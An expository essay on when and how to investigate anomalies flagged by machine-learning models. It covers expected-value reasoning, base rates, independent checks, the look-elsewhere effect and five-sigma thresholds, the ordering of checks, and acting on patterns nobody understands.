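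The main reason to investigate a flag is that missing a discovery or hazard can be far worse than making an unnecessary check, which wastes only the time and resources spent on it. As Peirce put it, adopting a hypothesis for testing "commits us to nothing".

### One rule for both cases

Both arguments follow from the same rule. Investigate a flag when the chance that it is real, *p*, times what knowing would be worth, *V*, exceeds the cost of the next check, *C*:

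*p* × *V* > *C*.

Suppose the next check costs $100. If a discovery would be worth $100,000, any flag with more than a 0.1% chance of being real is worth checking. If it would be worth only $5,000, the chance has to exceed 2%. People who favour dismissal and people who favour investigation can accept this same rule and disagree only about the numbers. The first group usually assumes a low chance (*p*) or a high cost (*C*), while the second assumes a high value (*V*).

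The rule counts only the cost of the next check because researchers can stop if the flag fails it. Spending $100 to look at the raw data doesn't commit anyone to a clinical trial. But the first check is pointless if nobody would pay for the later ones even if the flag passed.

Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, define the worth of pursuing an idea as its expected value for knowledge minus its expected practical cost. Scientists may accept the idea, reject it or remain undecided, and each outcome has its own probability, value and cost. Rejection can be valuable too. If a flag has a 2% chance of being a discovery worth $100,000 and a 50% chance of exposing a scanner fault worth $1,000 to know about, investigating it is worth $2,500 before costs ($2,000 + $500).

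Their model builds on work by the philosopher Rune Nyrup, whose *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* separates the question of which hypotheses to accept from that of which to pursue. A hypothesis that is probably false can therefore still be worth testing.

Faster tests can change which ideas scientists should pursue. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shape of a protein in seconds, whereas experiments can take weeks or months. When a tool speeds up the testing of a hundred modest ideas but not of one important idea, scientists may learn more by testing the modest ones. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues also warn of "illusions of pursuitworthiness", in which scientists overrate a model's suggestions because the model is fast and easy to use. A high score on held-back data is not enough to justify pursuing a suggestion, since a model can score well by using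 a shortcut.

The rule's weakest point is *p*, which people often have to guess. Peirce thought it a serious mistake to rely much on how likely a hypothesis seemed beforehand, except in extreme cases, because such judgments are mostly subjective. If one hypothesis takes two or three days to test and another takes a month, he would test the quick one first even if it seemed much less likely.

Researchers can better estimate what share of flags are real by thoroughly checking a random sample. If none of 200 is real, the share is probably below 1.5%. That would be low enough to justify stopping checks that cost $100 each if a discovery were worth $5,000, but not if it were worth $100,000.

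### Finding 20 records in a million

Suppose 20 of a million records contain something new. A detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Researchers then apply two further checks, each of which passes 90% of real cases and 5% of false ones. The checks are independent, which means that passing one makes a false flag no more likely to pass the other. On average, the results are:

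| Stage | Real cases left | False cases left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 20 | 999,980 | 0.002% |
| Flagged by the detector | 16 | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| Passed one check | 14.4 | 50 | 22% |
| Passed both checks | 13.0 | 2.5 | 84% |

A detector that wrongly flags only one ordinary record in a thousand can still produce over 60 false flags for every real anomaly, because ordinary records are so much more common. If only 2 in a million records were real anomalies, about 0.16% of the detector's flags would be right. Grosso and colleagues note that physicists have seen the same particle-identification method give a larger share of false identifications in data where the target particles were rarer.

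The effect of the checks is easier to follow in odds, the number of real cases for each false one. After the detector, the odds are 16/1,000, or 0.016. Each check multiplies them by 0.9/0.05, or 18, so they rise to 0.29 after the first check and 5.2 after the second. A third such check would raise the share of real cases from 84% to 99%, and a fourth could add at most one percentage point. Peirce makes the general point in *Economy of Research* that the value of knowledge grows more slowly as the knowledge becomes fuller.

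The order of the checks affects the total cost but not which flags survive. If one check costs $50 and the other $1,000, applying the cheaper one to all 1,016 flags and the more expensive one to the roughly 64 survivors costs about $115,000. The reverse order costs about $1,019,000.

Dismissing flags can also mean discarding real cases. Of the 20 real cases, the detector misses four, and the two checks wrongly reject about three more. Stricter checks would leave fewer false flags but would usually reject more real cases too.

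### Triangulation

The calculation depends heavily on the checks being independent. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 false flags come from an artefact that passes every check. After two checks, the remaining flags are 13 real cases, the 20 caused by the artefact, and about 2.5 other false flags. Real cases then make up about 37% of the remaining flags instead of 84%.

More checks of the same kind would not help. A third would leave the share at about 37%, and a fourth would lower it to 34%, because each check rejects some real cases but none of the artefacts. If the third check detected the artefact as well as it detects other errors, the share would rise to 91%. The decision rule must therefore also require that the check would give different results for real flags and the remaining false ones, because otherwise the check is worth nothing, however high *p* × *V* is.

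Triangulation means studying the same question with several independent methods and trusting the findings that match. Sociologists use it because none of their methods is fully reliable alone. An interview and an official record can both be wrong about someone's income, but they are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount for the same reason.

Buckner recommends triangulation, in which researchers train many kinds of neural network on the same data and are less likely to suspect an artefact if the same feature keeps appearing. But, as Buckner acknowledges, researchers often don't know which design choices produce which artefacts, so they can't be sure what to vary. For example, the non-robust features described earlier transferred well between architectures but poorly between training methods, so a researcher who varied only the architecture would have thought them more general than they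 are.

Varying the network also doesn't help with a fault in the data. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recommend several tests sensitive to different kinds of failure, since no single test is enough. Physicists can split data along physically meaningful boundaries, such as energy or the experiment they came from, instead of at random. The ATLAS and CMS teams also analyse similar questions separately and keep unpublished results from each other. This protects against a mistake in either analysis, though chance can still mislead both, as it did with the photon excess of 2015.

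When independent methods disagree, something is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show what. Cosmologists can infer the universe's expansion rate from the cosmic microwave background, or measure it using exploding stars and other distance indicators. The two answers conflict, and cosmologists still debate whether the cause is new physics or an error in one of the methods.

### Five sigma and the look-elsewhere effect

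Chance is the one origin of a flag that researchers can often calculate. Physicists express the strength of a result in standard deviations, written as the Greek letter sigma (σ). If nothing new is present, a result at least three sigma above the expected value occurs by chance about 0.135% of the time. But if researchers look in 1,000 independent places, the chance of at least one such result is

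1 − (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74.

This is called the look-elsewhere effect.

| Size of upward fluctuation | Chance in one look | Chance of at least one in 1,000 looks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 0.135% | 74% |
| 4 sigma | 0.0032% | 3% |
| 5 sigma | 0.00003% | 0.03% |

Particle physicists' five-sigma convention began as a rough correction for the false alarms that come from checking many graphs. Grosso and colleagues trace the argument to a 1968 survey by Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated that physicists were producing at least 100,000 potential bumps in graphs each year. At that rate, chance alone would produce about 135 bumps of three sigma and 3 of four sigma every year, but one of five sigma only about once in 35 years. Rosenfeld advised experimenters to treat anything weaker than five sigma as a reason to repeat the experiment.

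Researchers can now often calculate the correction for having searched in many places. When ATLAS announced the Higgs boson in 2012, the excess it reported was 5.9 sigma at the mass where it appeared, and 5.1 sigma after physicists allowed for the other masses they had searched. But how many places to count is partly a matter of judgment. A three-sigma bump might interest a student who counts only the places searched in one analysis, but not a laboratory director who counts every analysis done there.

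Machine learning makes the effect harder to calculate. A traditional search slides a fixed shape along a graph, so physicists can work out how many separate places it covers. A flexible network can fit accidental patterns of any shape anywhere in the data. To correct for this, researchers can simulate many datasets with nothing new in them, retrain the network on each, and count how often it produces a result as striking as the real one. Establishing five sigma this way takes about ten million retrainings. Training on one part of the data and testing on another takes less computing, but it leaves less data for the test, which may then miss a weak signal.

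A high sigma also offers limited protection against artefacts and other systematic errors. In *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, Lyons (2013) considers a result whose uncertainty comes mainly from such errors. If physicists have underestimated them by a factor of two, a five-sigma result is really 2.5 sigma, and is about 20,000 times as likely to occur by chance as they thought. According to *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013), once physicists have allowed for the many places a fluctuation could have appeared, the main question at around three sigma is whether they have found new physics or an error they failed to control, rather than whether the result is due to chance.

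A strong result against the accepted theory does not necessarily favour its rival, because both may be wrong. In an example from Lyons, the accepted theory predicts 10 events, a rival predicts 100, and an experiment records 31. This is more than five sigma above the accepted theory's prediction, but 31 events are still about 120 million times more probable under the accepted theory than under the rival.

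Lyons therefore suggests setting the threshold for each claim according to how surprising it is, how much it would matter, how widely physicists searched and how large the systematic errors might be. The suggested thresholds range from three sigma for a process that accepted theory predicts to more than eight for neutrinos that travel faster than light. Lyons means them to start a discussion, but they fit the decision rule well, because a claim that starts with a lower *p* needs stronger evidence to reach the same final probability.

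The threshold for flagging an anomaly should also depend on how the flag will be followed up. Grosso and colleagues propose that a general search for anomalies should flag anything above three sigma after correction for the look-elsewhere effect. Physicists would then test each flag on fresh data, and would need five sigma after correction to claim a discovery. The data must be fresh because a chance bump will still be there if they test the same data again.

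The same paper uses a simulation of 50 searches, ten of which contained a real signal, to show that stricter corrections miss more signals. With no correction, 85% of trials flagged at least one empty search. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of searches, reduced this to 4% but found only 3.4 of the ten signals on average. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which instead limits the expected share of flags that are false, found 4.9. About 4% of its flags were false on average, although 22% of trials included at least one false flag. The procedure is therefore a good choice when each flag leads only to another check, but not when a flag leads to an announcement.

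### Checks in order of cost

A sensible sequence starts with cheap checks that remove common errors. The following order suits most flags:

1. **Look at the raw data and labels.** This can rule out recording errors, such as a scan attached to the wrong patient, and may reveal an obvious shortcut or image fault.
2. **Retrain the model with other random starting weights and other architectures.** If the flag persists, it is probably not a quirk of one network. It may still come from the data that all the networks shared.
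3. **Test the pattern on data from another source.** A new sample makes chance less likely. A different hospital, instrument or processing method can also expose shortcuts and artefacts that belong to the first one.
4. **Alter the suspected feature and leave everything else alone.** If erasing the letters from an X-ray changes the verdict, the model was using them as a shortcut. If altering the feature makes no difference, the researchers have misidentified what the model relies on.
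5. **Make a new prediction and test it.** A real pattern should usually predict something that played no part in finding it. This helps to rule out artefacts that survived the earlier checks, and explanations that people invented to fit the original flag.
6. **Look for a mechanism.** A tested account of how the pattern arises can show whether it belongs to the world or to the method, and when it is likely to fail.

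The order is only a default, because retraining a very large model can cost more than analysing a second dataset that already exists, and the researchers may have reason to suspect a particular fault. For instance, every network trained on the COVID-19 X-rays could have learned the same letters, so retraining would have been a poor choice.

Researchers should decide what counts as passing a check before they run it, or they may keep adjusting the check until they like the answer. For this reason, physicists often use blind analysis, in which they hide the final result, or shift it by an unknown amount, until they have settled every step of the method. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues also recommend closure tests, in which researchers apply their whole method to simulated data and see whether it recovers the answer they put in. A method that fails this test is unreliable, but one that passes may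 still fail on real data if the simulation leaves something out.

AI systems can run many more of these tests than a team of people can. But Cruz-Martinez and colleagues point out that a system that can propose a hundred possible faults can also propose as many plausible explanations for any anomaly, and somebody has to decide which to take seriously.

### Investigating a flag and acting on it

A flag can justify an investigation even when it is too weak to support a conclusion. Duede argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) that scientists can use a network's output as a guide without understanding how the network produced it, provided they justify the eventual finding in some other way.

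In one of Duede's examples, mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometric properties and its signature, a number that comes from an algebraic description of the knot. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for chance. By measuring which inputs affected the predictions most, they narrowed the geometric properties down to three. They used these to form a conjecture, found exceptions, and refined it into a theorem, which they proved. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so it would be valid even if the network had been right by luck.

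Scientists cannot separate the two so easily when the network's verdict is itself the basis for a decision. The probability required then depends on what happens if the verdict is wrong. Suppose treating a patient whose flag is real does good worth 10 units, and treating one whose flag is false does harm worth 40. Treatment helps on average only if

*p* × 10 > (1 − *p*) × 40,

so *p* must exceed 80%. In the example of the million records, flags that passed two independent checks were real 84% of the time, which is just enough. With the hidden artefact the figure was 37%, and treatment would do much more harm than good. An investigation could reasonably continue in either case.

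Sometimes the evidence that justifies investigating a flag also justifies acting on it. If a flag suggests that a batch of medicine is contaminated, it may be right to hold the batch back while someone tests it. If the delay has a 1.6% chance of preventing $1 million in harm, it is worthwhile as long as it costs less than $16,000. Holding the batch back is cheap and reversible, so it requires less evidence than destroying it would.

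### Using a pattern that nobody understands

When a pattern passes every other check but no one has found a mechanism, people have to decide whether to use it anyway. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. Waiting would have been foolish, because patients could tell that it worked.

Buckner suggests that understanding is only one of the things people want from an explanation. This draws on Ylikoski and Kuorikoski (2010), who, in *Dissecting explanatory power*, distinguish five ways in which an explanation can be good:

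| Dimension | What it means |
|---|---|
| Non-sensitivity | It still holds when background conditions change |
| Precision | It specifies closely what it explains |
| Factual accuracy | It gets the facts right |
| Integration | It fits with other knowledge |
| Cognitive salience | People can easily grasp it and reason with it |

These qualities are partly independent and often conflict. Before Bohr, Rydberg's formula for the colours of hydrogen was precise, accurate and easy to use, but it had little connection to any theory of the atom. A network's feature might be precise and hold across many conditions, yet be impossible for people to understand. Buckner thinks its other strengths could make up for this in some applications.

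The comparison assumes that the feature explains something, which is doubtful if it only predicts. Ylikoski and Kuorikoski judge explanations by how well they help us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A falling barometer can be used to forecast a storm, but changing its reading wouldn't change the weather. Until researchers show that changing whatever the feature measures also changes the outcome, people can use the pattern to forecast but not to choose what to change.

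An unexplained pattern can fail without warning, even when it is used only for prediction. Tests might show that it holds in ten hospitals, but without knowing the mechanism, people may not realize that it depends on a type of scanner that an eleventh doesn't have. Familiar patterns can fail in this way too, but people often know enough about them to expect it. Biologists guard against such failures when they use AlphaFold. According to Curtis-Trudel and colleagues, they treat its predictions as starting hypotheses, check them against what they already know about proteins, and distrust them for kinds of protein where the program is known to do badly.

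Another objection is that a defendant jailed because of an unexplained score cannot challenge the reasoning, since nobody knows what it is. Better accuracy does not solve this, because the defendant is entitled to reasons as well as a low error rate. The objection is weaker when an astronomer uses the pattern only to decide where to point a telescope.

How much we rely on an unexplained pattern should therefore depend on what would catch its mistakes. When a score only decides who gets an extra scan, as in the Swedish mammogram trial, the scan can catch them. A hospital that used a score to choose who has surgery would have no such check, so it would first need a randomised trial showing that patients chosen this way do better. It would also need to keep comparing the score with patients' outcomes, including those of some patients it did not flag, because a change of scanner or population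 could make the pattern unreliable after the trial.
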